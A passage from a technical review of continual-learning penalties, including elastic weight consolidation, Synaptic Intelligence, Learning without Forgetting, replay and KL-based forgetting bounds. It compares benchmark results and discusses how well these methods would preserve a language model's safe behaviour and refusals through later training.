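A weight penalty is therefore a local approximation to an output penalty measured on old inputs. Unlike Learning without Forgetting, elastic weight consolidation uses the old inputs, but only once, to compute F, after which the developer can discard them. A developer could compute F on a confidential set of safety tests and apply the penalty in later training without exposing the tests again. The method requires storing one number per parameter in addition to the reference model's values. The choice of old inputs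 matters because F contains no information about behaviour that those inputs didn't elicit.

The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the reference model, and training can quickly move the parameters too far away. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how far the parameters can move before the approximation becomes unreliable, then tracked them during reinforcement learning. The parameters passed that limit within about 120 steps in 600-step runs.

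Kumar and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take both pictures and text. In one severe failure, training the 4-billion-parameter version on medical questions with the penalty lowered its score on reading documents from 64.4 to 3.8. The same training without the penalty left the score at 65.3. On a navigation task, the penalty worked well, and no benchmark score ended more than 0.6 points below its starting value. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to computing F once and never updating it. That would fit with the Atari noise test, since a strong penalty on some weights pushes the change into others, whose F values may have been too low. But each result comes from a single run, so the cause is uncertain.

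### Confident behaviour

An example shows one way the approximation fails. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its probability of yes is p. The model computes p from a logit z = ln[p/(1 − p)], a raw score that can take any value. The Fisher value with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). If the reference model answers yes 99% of the time, its logit is 4.60 and the Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

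Now let training push the probability down to 50%, which moves the logit to 0. By the quadratic formula, this costs ½ × 0.0099 × 4.60² ≈ 0.10 nats. The true divergence, D(reference‖updated), is 0.64 nats, about six times as much. The error grows with the reference model's confidence:

| Reference probability of yes | Fisher value | Cost of a fall to 50%, quadratic formula | Cost of a fall to 50%, true KL divergence |
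|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.024 | 0.69 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.69 |

As the old behaviour becomes more reliable, the true penalty for losing it rises slightly while the quadratic penalty falls towards zero. This happens because F measures only how the model's probabilities respond to small changes in its logit. When the model is very confident, that response is tiny, even though the probabilities respond strongly to large changes. For a drop from 99% to 98%, the quadratic penalty is much closer to the true one, at 0.0024 nats against 0.0031.

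The quadratic penalty also pulls the model back towards the old behaviour less strongly than the true divergence does, and this pull counterbalances the new task during training. Once the probability has dropped from 99% to 50%, the slope with respect to the logit is 0.49 for the true divergence and only 0.045 for the quadratic penalty.

The quadratic formula also gives the same value for equal changes in opposite directions. It gives the same 0.10 nats if the model goes from 99% to about 99.99% certain, a harmless change with a true divergence of 0.04. It also gives the same value for both directions of KL divergence, because they have the same curvature at the reference model.

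A larger λ does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the penalty on every weight by the same factor. Behaviour that the reference model shows half the time has a Fisher value of 0.25, about 25 times that of behaviour it shows 99% of the time, so the penalty restricts changes to the uncertain behaviour much more strongly.

The same weakness may affect a language model's refusals, though none of these experiments tested this. A well-trained model refuses blatantly harmful requests almost every time, so those requests should contribute little to F, and the penalty would protect the refusals less than their reliability suggests. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because a weight's Fisher value also depends on how strongly the weight moves the logit, and because borderline requests, which the model refuses about half the time, would contribute far more. Including many borderline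 requests when computing F would probably help protect refusals.

### Weights that act together

The diagonal approximation adds a separate error because it leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose a logit is the sum of 1,000 weights. If every weight rises by 0.001, the logit rises by 1, but the diagonal formula adds up 1,000 squared changes and gives a penalty 1,000 times too small. If half the weights rise and half fall by the same amount, the logit does not change, but the diagonal formula gives the same penalty as before.

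*Layers Matter* (2026) proves that this example is the worst case. In a layer with d parameters, the sharpest curvature can be anywhere from one to d times the average diagonal value. Two layers with the same average Fisher value can therefore differ greatly in how much forgetting a change would cause, yet elastic weight consolidation treats them alike. The ratio reaches d when the Fisher matrix has rank one, so that all the curvature lies along a single direction. Trained networks tend to be close to this case, with curvature in only a few directions.

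Measuring this error directly requires a model small enough that the full matrix can be computed. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured it in a small diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. A single direction, the average gradient, captured much more of the matrix at medium and high noise levels and takes no more storage than the diagonal. They used this direction in a new version of the penalty, which they combined with replay of generated pictures. The combination more than halved forgetting on ImageNet compared with their baselines. Their argument for the single direction depends on how diffusion models handle noise, so it may not carry over to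 language models.

Another approach is to bound the error, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) does for its own penalty on parameter movement. Its bound includes the interactions between weights.

### Ways of computing F

Kirkpatrick and colleagues called the Fisher values easy to calculate but did not say how they calculated them. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), they had used the "true" Fisher information defined above, but this emerged only after other researchers had written their own versions. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on two small benchmarks, each divided into five tasks with two categories per task. The table gives each version's average accuracy over all tasks after training with its best λ, and its total training time on CIFAR-10, the harder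 benchmark.

| How F is computed | Digits, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly: every old example, every possible label | 99.1 | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exactly, but on only 500 old examples | 98.9 | 84.6 | 668 |
| One label per example, drawn from the model's probabilities | 99.1 | 83.8 | 817 |
| One label per example, the correct one ("empirical" Fisher) | 99.1 | 83.3 | 817 |
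| Correct labels, gradients combined in batches of 128 before squaring | 99.1 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.4 | 69.5 | 627 |

Any version was far better than none, and on CIFAR-10 the exact calculation beat the faster approximations by one to two points. Van de Ven recommends computing F exactly on fewer examples if time is short.

The versions differed much more in the λ they needed, with the batched one requiring a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Gradients from different examples point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, so squaring their average, as the batched version does, gives a much smaller number than averaging their squares. If the gradients are independent and average to zero, a batch of n examples shrinks F by a factor of n. A researcher who copies λ from one paper and the code for F from another could therefore end up with almost no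 penalty. Van de Ven thinks the batched version is probably the most common, because two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it.

The same mistake can make the quadratic KL approximation look much worse than it is. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested the approximation on a language model and found that predicted and measured changes differed by a factor of 196 to 383. The code had averaged gradients over chunks of 1,024 tokens before squaring them, which could shrink F by a factor of about 1,000, enough to explain the gap.

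Using only the correct labels is a particular problem when the model is confident. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to that answer's logit is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true Fisher value of 0.0099. Chaudhry and colleagues warned in 2018 that these values can be nearly zero at the end of training, which leaves the old task almost unprotected. They proposed keeping a running average of F during training, which partly solves the problem.

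Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, reverse the sign of every logit while computing F. In the same example, the model's probability for the correct answer becomes 0.01, and the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. The penalty is then strongest on changes to the weights behind the model's most confident behaviour. They tested this on 100 ImageNet categories, teaching the network 50 at first and then ten at a time. Final accuracy was 66.2% with the reversed logits, compared with 11.4% for ordinary elastic weight consolidation.

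Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, since Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the two libraries that van de Ven found to combine gradients before squaring them. The improved version also no longer approximates the KL divergence for small changes in the weights. Its success suggests that the theoretically correct weighting may be the wrong choice when training changes the weights a lot.

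A shortcut that takes less computation is to reuse the running average of each parameter's squared gradients, which common training algorithms already keep to adjust the size of that parameter's steps. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) rescaled this average and used it in place of F. Both the average and F worked significantly better than weighting all parameters equally, so even a rough measure of importance is apparently much better than none.

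### Synaptic Intelligence

Synaptic Intelligence measures a parameter's importance throughout training on a task, rather than at the end. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, credit each parameter with its share of the fall in the loss. At every training step they multiply the parameter's gradient by its change, then add up these products over the whole task and reverse the sign. The total ωᵢ estimates how much parameter i lowered the loss. The importance is

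Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / [(total change in θᵢ)² + ξ],

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After several tasks, Ωᵢ is the sum of these values. The penalty has the familiar form c Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², with c as the penalty strength.

Dividing by the squared change recovers the curvature. Suppose the old loss is ½h(w − w*)² and training moves w a distance d to the minimum. The loss falls by ½hd², so the importance is h/2 and the penalty with c = 1 equals the old loss. The empirical Fisher value at the minimum would be zero because the gradient is zero there. Synaptic Intelligence also avoids a separate pass over the old data and, unlike the exact Fisher calculation, does not require more computation as the number of possible outputs grows.

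Zenke and colleagues trained a network on five pairs of digits in turn. Accuracy on the first two pairs dropped to chance without the penalty but only slightly with it. On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, the penalty gave results comparable to those of elastic weight consolidation. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five sets of ten categories from CIFAR-100. The network was about equally accurate on old and recent tasks with the penalty, whereas without it accuracy was steadily lower for older tasks.

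The method apparently works for a different reason than its inventors gave. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, noticed that it uses the same small batch of examples to estimate the gradient and to update the parameters. Random noise in the gradient therefore appears in both factors of the importance estimate, and its square inflates the result. Benzing tested a version without the noise term, which scored 96.3% on shuffled digits and 72.5% on the CIFAR tasks, below the original's 97.2% and 74.4%. A version with only the noise term, which should contain no information about a parameter's contribution to the loss, scored 97.2% and 75.1%.

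Benzing shows that the noise term approximates the square root of the Fisher information, as does a third method, Memory Aware Synapses, which measures how sensitive the size of a network's output is to each parameter. All three methods scored within about one point of each other on both benchmarks. If this explanation is right, Synaptic Intelligence should do worse with larger batches, which have less noise and so give a poorer approximation. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on the CIFAR tasks fell to 70.0%, while a version that Benzing designed to estimate the square root directly reached 74.4%.

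## How well each penalty prevented forgetting in benchmark comparisons

Learning without Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation preserved nearly everything a network had learned in some experiments and almost nothing in others. Much of the difference depends on whether the network is given, at test time, the task each picture belongs to. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias sorted benchmarks into three conditions on this basis and compared the same methods in each.

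### Three test conditions

The main example divides handwritten digits into five pairs. The network learns to distinguish 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, without returning to earlier pairs.

In the "told" condition, the tester tells the network which pair each picture comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits and can have separate output units for each pair. In the "not told" condition, the network is not given the pair and does not need it, because the task is always to classify the digit as even or odd. In the "must work out" condition, the network has to choose among all ten digits. It must therefore distinguish a 0 from a 6, for example, although the two never appeared in the same round of training.

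Van de Ven and colleagues give an everyday example of each condition. Someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing. A driver who meets new weather still has the same job. A network that learns to recognise pianos and guitars, then saxophones and violins, may have to tell all four apart. The paper also points out that a developer can easily avoid forgetting in the "told" condition by training a separate network for each task. An agent that should be honest in every kind of work is closest to the "not told" condition, because the required behaviour stays the same while the inputs change.

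### Split digits and shuffled pixels

Van de Ven and Tolias used the same small network for every method and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the percentage accuracy across all five pairs after training on the last pair.

| Method | Told | Not told | Must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
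| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generated replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| Joint training on all digits | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

Generated replay uses a second network to produce pictures resembling the earlier digits, and the reference model's outputs on those pictures serve as targets.

When the network knew the pair of digits, elastic weight consolidation closed 92% of the gap between no protection and joint training, and Learning without Forgetting closed 99%. When it was not told the pair, they closed only 12% and 31%. When it had to name the digit, elastic weight consolidation made practically no difference. A network that named every 8 and 9 correctly and missed everything else would score 20%.

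Learning without Forgetting did better than the weight penalties in all three conditions, even though it compared outputs only on the new digits. A picture of a 2 is apparently similar enough to a 0 or a 1 that the reference model's outputs on it carry useful information about those digits.

The ranking reversed when each of the ten tasks used all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled into a different random order. In the "not told" condition, elastic weight consolidation reached 94.3%, close to the 97.6% of joint training. Learning without Forgetting reached 72.6%, below the 78.5% of a network with no protection.

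Van de Ven and Tolias attribute the penalty's failure to the random shuffles, which leave the inputs of different tasks uncorrelated. A newly shuffled picture is close to noise for the reference model, so its output carries little information about how it handled the old shuffle. The penalty can also conflict with the new labels. If the reference model classifies a shuffled 7 as a 3, the penalty trains the updated network to keep predicting 3 while the new label trains it to predict 7. The penalty's share of the loss also grew with the number of tasks, and by the tenth task its weight was nine times that of the new labels.

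Contradictory targets cannot fully explain this result. In the "told" condition, each shuffle had its own output units, so the two losses did not set conflicting targets for the same outputs, yet Learning without Forgetting still scored 69.8%, compared with 81.8% for no protection. Preserving meaningless outputs probably also restricted the shared layers.

Elastic weight consolidation avoids this problem because it measures each weight's importance on the old pictures, so it does not matter what the new ones look like. Shuffled pixels also suit it unusually well because every task uses the same ten labels and, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues found, the network uses different early-layer weights for very different shuffles.

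Unlike a weight penalty, an output penalty measured on new inputs therefore needs those inputs to resemble the old ones. A weight penalty would then be the better choice for an agent that moves into unfamiliar work, if other conditions were as favourable as with shuffled digits. But when the network also had to identify which shuffle had been applied, elastic weight consolidation scored only 25.0% and Learning without Forgetting 22.6%, against 96.4% for generated replay with distillation.

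### Classes the network never sees together

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) prove in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that protecting old weights cannot guarantee success in the "must work out" condition. Their proof is about a network that turns a picture into features, multiplies those features by a set of weights for each label to get that label's score, and outputs the label with the highest score.

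To keep classifying an old picture correctly, the network must score the picture's own label above every new label. But the weights for the new labels do not exist during the old training, and the old picture is no longer available during the new training, so no training step compares these scores or corrects them if they are in the wrong order.

A numerical example from the paper has two old points, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and one label for each. The old labels, A and B, have weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Training on two new points then produces labels C and D, with weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which separate the new points from each other. The old points now receive these scores:

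| Old point | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The network assigns both points to new labels, but the weights for A and B have not changed, so a weight penalty would be zero. If a tester specified that the points came from the old task, the network would still classify both correctly.

The features a network learns can also be inadequate. A network that learns to tell white cats from black cats, and later white dogs from black dogs, can succeed at both tasks using only colour. Neither task requires it to tell cats from dogs, and a penalty cannot preserve a distinction the network never learned.

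Lesort and colleagues compared methods on three sets of ten categories: digits, clothing and Japanese characters. When the network was told which set an image came from, elastic weight consolidation did much better than plain fine-tuning. When the network had to choose among all 30 labels, elastic weight consolidation did almost as badly as fine-tuning. Replay of 100 stored images per category worked well in both conditions. Lesort and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths in the easier condition and reused them in the harder one, which may have reduced the penalties' accuracy. But van de Ven and Tolias searched for the best strength in each condition and found the same failure. They also found that, in the harder condition, replay with only one stored example per class beat every weight penalty.

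The proof shows that success is not guaranteed, but not that it is impossible. Recent results from Liu and Chang illustrate the difference. They divided 100 ImageNet categories equally into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, stored no images from earlier tasks, and had the network choose among all the categories it had learned. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
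|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 17.8 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 45.3 | 24.4 | 11.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation with reversed logits | 54.8 | 35.0 | 17.2 |

With 5, 10 and 20 tasks, a network that classified only its latest task correctly would score 20%, 10% and 5%. Ordinary elastic weight consolidation scored barely higher. Reversing the logits raised accuracy to between 2.6 and 3.3 times that of the ordinary method. A better weight penalty can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy without any old data, but the network had still forgotten most of the 100 categories after 20 tasks.

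The size of the initial training also matters. When the network learned 40 categories at the start and then three more in each of 20 rounds, the version with reversed logits finished at 43.4%. A developer who makes small additions to a broadly trained model is in a similar position, though that would still be a poor result for behaviour that matters.

The proof covers only weight penalties, but an output penalty measured on new inputs has the same gap, because it doesn't measure the model's scores for new labels on old inputs. An output penalty measured on old inputs can close the gap by setting the target probability of every new label to zero on those inputs, as generated replay with distillation does.

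Van de Ven and Tolias used the same zero targets for Learning without Forgetting, where they are counterproductive because the penalty lowers the probability of the correct answer, for example on a picture of a 2. Li and Hoiem's original loss compared only the old labels, so the score of 23.9% may understate their method's performance.

### How far the argument reaches beyond classification

Lesort and colleagues extend their argument to reinforcement learning in which each task has its own set of actions. An agent that learned to steer in one task and to grip in another would never have compared the two in the same situation. The supervision is also weaker, since rewards are often rare and do not identify the right action.

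A language model is different because it has the same set of tokens before and after an update. The reference model already gives a probability to every possible reply to a dangerous request, including replies that comply. A penalty measured on such requests can therefore constrain the choice between refusing and complying, so the proof does not literally apply. An agent that gains new tools is closer to the original case if the model represents the tools' commands as new outputs.

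The point about features applies more readily to AI agents. An agent may need to distinguish legitimate requests in its new work from harmful ones that look similar, and it may never have seen the two kinds together. A large language model's original training probably included many such distinctions, so the problem should be less severe than for a network with no prior training.

*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* presents evidence that training in separate stages hurts performance even when no new classes appear. Hess, Jha and colleagues first trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones in clean pictures, then small digits from large ones in noisy pictures. They tested whether its features could be used to tell odd digits from even ones in noisy pictures. An ensemble that kept a copy of the network from each stage, and so forgot nothing, did worse than a network trained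 on both kinds of picture together, because the ensemble had not learned to combine what it learned in each stage.

They then divided 100 ImageNet categories at random into four parts, so that each part contained the same kinds of picture, and trained on one part after another. To measure feature quality, they froze the network and trained a new classifier on it with all the data. Accuracy was 78.3% with plain sequential training, 79.9% with Learning without Forgetting, 80.6% with the ensemble and 82.8% when each round included all the earlier data. The output penalty recovered about 73% of what the ensemble gained by forgetting nothing, but the ensemble was still 2.2 points below training on the data together.

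Replay did better than the output penalty, which stored no pictures, only when it stored many. It reached 79.4% with about 3% of each earlier part stored, 80.6% with 15% and 81.3% with 30%. These gaps are far smaller than the collapse in the "must work out" condition, and nobody yet knows whether they grow or shrink in models with billions of parameters.

If the effect holds for agents, even perfectly preserving old behaviour would not ensure that it extends to new settings. A model might still refuse harmful requests in conversation, where it learned to refuse them, but not when using software it learned to operate later.

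### Longer and more varied sequences

Oren and Wolf kept Learning without Forgetting effective over 40 tasks, but all of them came from one collection of similar small pictures. In *Efficient Rehearsal Free Zero Forgetting Continual Learning Using Adaptive Weight Modulation*, Sverdlov and Ullman (2023) tested the method on a more varied sequence. They started with MobileNet V3, a compact network trained on ImageNet, and then trained it on cars, sketches, paintings and food in turn. They also gave the network the task label for each picture. The network's accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows.

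| After training on | ImageNet | Cars | Sketches | Paintings | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | | | | |
| Cars | 71.2 | 78.5 | | | |
| Sketches | 54.0 | 44.2 | 75.3 | | |
| Paintings | 47.7 | 19.7 | 66.0 | 67.8 | |
| Food | 31.2 | 7.7 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 78.5 |

The first addition lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 3.6 points, similar to the losses in Li and Hoiem's original experiments. After three more additions, ImageNet accuracy was less than half its starting value and the network had lost nearly all of what it had learned about cars, which a test with a single update would not have shown.

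For each dataset, Sverdlov and Ullman chose a penalty strength that let the network match the accuracy of their own method, which gives each task its own extra parameters. This ensured that the network learned each new task well at the expense of the old ones, so it would presumably have forgotten less with a stronger penalty. Even so, the contrast with Oren and Wolf suggests that the number of updates matters less than how much the inputs change between them. The network's small size may also have contributed to the forgetting, since Sverdlov and Ullman found that smaller networks tend to forget more.

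Weight penalties have similar trouble with varied tasks. Liu and Chang took a pretrained model for pictures and text and trained it on four datasets in a row. The model learned first to answer questions about pictures, then to judge statements about pairs of photographs, then to decide whether a picture supports a statement, and finally to answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense. With ordinary elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the picture questions fell from 67.9% to 18.7%, and accuracy on the photograph pairs fell from 72.9% to 52.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

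With reversed logits, the final scores on these two tasks were 33.6% and 66.5%. Accuracy on the last task was about 59% with either version, so the improvement in retention did not come from learning less. But the model lost half its accuracy on the first task after only three more rounds of training.

### Robot tasks, where a penalty beat replay

Replay is not always the safer choice. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window, and then on the same ten again. The network had separate output units for each task, so this was the "told" condition. Each method trained for a million steps per task, and most results are averages over 20 runs.

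| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Weight penalty, all weights alike | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Forgetting is the average drop in success rate on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer compares how quickly the network learned each task with how quickly a new network would have learned it. Zero means the two were equally fast, and a negative number means the network learned more slowly than a new one would have.

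Elastic weight consolidation finished with five times the success rate of full replay, and nearly matched the 0.65 that the best version of joint training achieved. Replay scored low because it learned very little in the first place, though it retained most of what it learned. Its average success rate right after training on each task (the final success rate plus the forgetting) was 0.19, compared with 0.62 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.78 for plain fine-tuning.

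Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm explains the result. It trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward they will bring. Only the actor has to remember old tasks, so they applied elastic weight consolidation to the actor alone and let the critic adapt freely. With replay, the critic also had to keep fitting old experience. The result is good evidence that replay can interfere with reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that weight penalties are better in general.

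The weight penalties also slowed learning. With elastic weight consolidation the robot learned new tasks somewhat more slowly than a new network would have, and with the plain penalty it learned them much more slowly. Every method had less forward transfer when the robot went through the ten tasks a second time. PackNet did best by reserving and freezing a share of the weights for each task, but it must be given the current task and the total number of tasks, and a developer of a general-purpose agent rarely knows either.

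More recent work on reinforcement learning is less favourable to the penalty. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that control physical systems. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting in one type of agent but did not stop it. In another type, which used the same kind of algorithm as *Continual World*, replaying stored experience did help preserve old behaviour, as long as the store kept enough examples from earlier tasks. Whether replay works in reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the tasks and the set-up.

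### Choosing the penalty strength

All these comparisons depend on the penalty strength λ, and a poor choice can make a method look useless. Several earlier studies had reported that elastic weight consolidation failed on split digits even in the "told" condition. Van de Ven and Tolias reached 98.6% because they tried a much wider range of values, and the best value was several orders of magnitude larger than researchers usually consider. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the network becomes very confident and its Fisher values shrink. A very large λ could compensate for the small Fisher values in this case because every task was about equally easy.

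The researchers chose the penalty's strength by training on the whole sequence with each value and comparing the results on the test data of every task. They acknowledge that this breaks the rules of continual learning, because it uses data from tasks the network has not reached yet, but they wanted to give the methods competing with generated replay the best possible chance. The scores for elastic weight consolidation are therefore close to the best it could do on these tasks, and a developer without access to future tasks should expect lower scores.

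Learning without Forgetting lacked this advantage because its penalty strength, λ, followed a fixed formula based on the number of tasks. This is probably why it could do worse than no protection on shuffled pixels. At λ = 0 the method is identical to plain training, so a search that included very small values would have found a setting about as good as no protection.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that changing the settings of elastic weight consolidation made little difference to forgetting. It also cites other researchers who could not find settings that prevented forgetting and still let the agent learn new tasks.

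Taking a value of λ from published work is unreliable too, because the best λ varied so much in van de Ven's comparison of Fisher calculations. The published tests may also be easier than the intended use. For example, *Fishers for Free?* tested elastic weight consolidation only in the "told" condition, citing the method's poor record in the other two conditions.

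## The inputs on which an output penalty is measured

An output penalty directly constrains a model's behaviour only on the inputs used to compute the penalty during training. On other inputs, the model keeps its old behaviour only if the parameter changes happen to leave it intact. Li and Hoiem point out that a network would keep its old accuracy exactly if its outputs stayed the same on all relevant images, but that the new task's images may represent these poorly. Rannen Triki and colleagues add that Learning without Forgetting has no direct guarantee when the old and new inputs come from unrelated distributions, which fits its failure on images with shuffled pixels.

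### A rare situation

Suppose a model acts safely 99% of the time in some rare situation, and an update reduces this to 1%. The KL divergence in that situation is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats,

about seven times the cost of a fall from 99% to 50%. But training minimizes the average penalty over all the inputs it uses. If the situation makes up 0.1% of those inputs and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.0045 nats. A harmless habit, such as opening with a greeting, would cost about as much if its frequency fell from 90% to 87% on every input. The penalty treats these two changes as equally bad.

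If the situation never occurs among the penalty's inputs, the flip adds nothing to the penalty at any strength λ. If the situation is rare, a larger λ helps, but it also increases the penalty on every useful change by the same factor.

### How far matching outputs carries over

Matching outputs on some inputs can also preserve behaviour on inputs where the penalty isn't measured. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match a larger one's outputs on handwritten digits, leaving out every 3. The small network then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set (13%), compared with under 1% of the other digits. Most of these errors occurred because the network's bias for the label 3, a constant added to that label's score, was much too low. With a higher bias, the network classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had learned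 what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to that label on other digits.

When they used only 7s and 8s, the small network misclassified 47.3% of the whole test set, or 13.2% after a similar correction. Outputs on a few kinds of input can therefore carry a lot of information about other kinds. But the researchers chose both corrections using test pictures that included the missing digits. A developer who didn't know that a situation was missing would have no such test examples, and the model might act wrongly in that situation despite having learned most of what it needed.

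Reference anchoring is easier in that the updated model starts with the old behaviour instead of having to learn it from scratch, but harder in that the new training may push that behaviour in the wrong direction.

### A bound on forgetting

An output penalty does come with a guarantee if training computes it on old inputs. Luo and colleagues prove one in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. Suppose each response to a prompt earns a reward, and let B be the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Let H be the maximum response length in tokens. Let K be the mean of D(reference‖updated) per token, averaged over old prompts and over positions in the reference model's own responses. Then

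loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H·K/2).

The proof has four steps.

1. For a single prompt, compare the probabilities that the two models give to whole responses. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The models' average rewards can differ by at most B times this distance.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses.
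3. Now average over prompts. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average (Jensen's inequality), so the limit also holds with the average value of D.
4. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum over tokens. The average D is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each position, which is H·K.

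If rewards range from 0 to 1 and K is 0.02 nats, the average reward for a one-token answer can fall by at most √0.01 = 0.1. The limit rises to 1 for a 100-token response and to √10 ≈ 3.2 for a thousand tokens. Neither limit guarantees anything, because the reward can't fall by more than 1. To limit the loss to 0.1 over a thousand tokens, a developer would have to keep K at or below 0.00002.

This is a worst case, and the real loss may be much smaller, since many changes in token probabilities only affect wording. But a small K does not by itself rule out a large change in behavior, because a model's first few tokens may largely determine whether it refuses a request. If the whole 4.5-nat flip happened at the first token of a thousand-token response, it would add only 0.0045 to the mean per token.

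The bound also limits only the average loss of reward over prompts. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for acting safely and 0 otherwise, and the flip again affects one prompt in a thousand. The divergence over whole responses then averages 0.0045 nats, so the bound limits the loss of average reward to 0.047. The actual loss is about 0.001. Both numbers are small, yet the model now almost always acts unsafely in the rare situation. Applied to that situation alone, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. To guarantee from the average alone that the rate of safe behaviour in that situation falls by no more than ten percentage points, a developer would need to keep the average divergence over whole responses below 0.00002 nats.

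Luo and colleagues use the bound to criticize the KL penalty in common reinforcement-learning methods, which compares the two models on prompts from the new task. They argue that this comparison can replace one on old prompts only if the two sets of prompts are sufficiently alike, and in their experiments the penalty did not reliably improve retention. The usual penalty also reverses the direction of the divergence, but this matters less because total variation distance is symmetric. The same proof works in the other direction if the responses come from the updated model, provided the prompts are still old ones.

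Old prompts can be hard to keep, though. Luo and colleagues consider the ideal penalty impractical for large models because it requires old data, which may be private, and extra computation to generate and score the reference model's responses. Other researchers have tried to find or make substitutes for the old data.

### Random inputs and outside data

The simplest substitute for old data is random noise. In 1995 Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, which feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs and mixes these input-output pairs into the new training data. It requires only a copy of the old network. According to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), researchers have also proposed the procedure as a model of how dreaming helps the brain consolidate memories. Robins and McCallum later applied pseudorehearsal to Hopfield networks, which store patterns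 and recall them from partial cues, and found that it improved retention, particularly when the generated items resembled the real ones.

That condition is the main obstacle in larger networks. *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021) reports that noise partly prevented forgetting in Robins's experiments but fails for deep image classifiers, because random pixels have a very different structure from real pictures. Random tokens would presumably be no better for a language model, since they would almost never form a request a user might make. Pseudorehearsal raises no privacy concerns and doesn't require the developer to list important situations, but its random inputs are unlikely to include them.

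Real inputs from other sources are more useful. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (2019), Lee, Lee and colleagues taught a network the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, ten at a time. They drew extra pictures from two large collections, after removing any that belonged to the 100 categories. Before each round, they ran the old network on up to a million of the remaining pictures and kept the ones it most confidently assigned to each old category. These made up 30% of the extra pictures, and random ones made up the rest. They then used the old network's outputs as training targets.

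The table compares ways of choosing the outside pictures. Accuracy is the average over all categories learned so far, and forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier categories.

| Outside pictures | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 12.1 |
| Random | 67.6 | 9.0 |
| Chosen by the old network's confidence | 66.0 | 7.8 |
| 30% chosen, 70% random | 68.1 | 7.7 |

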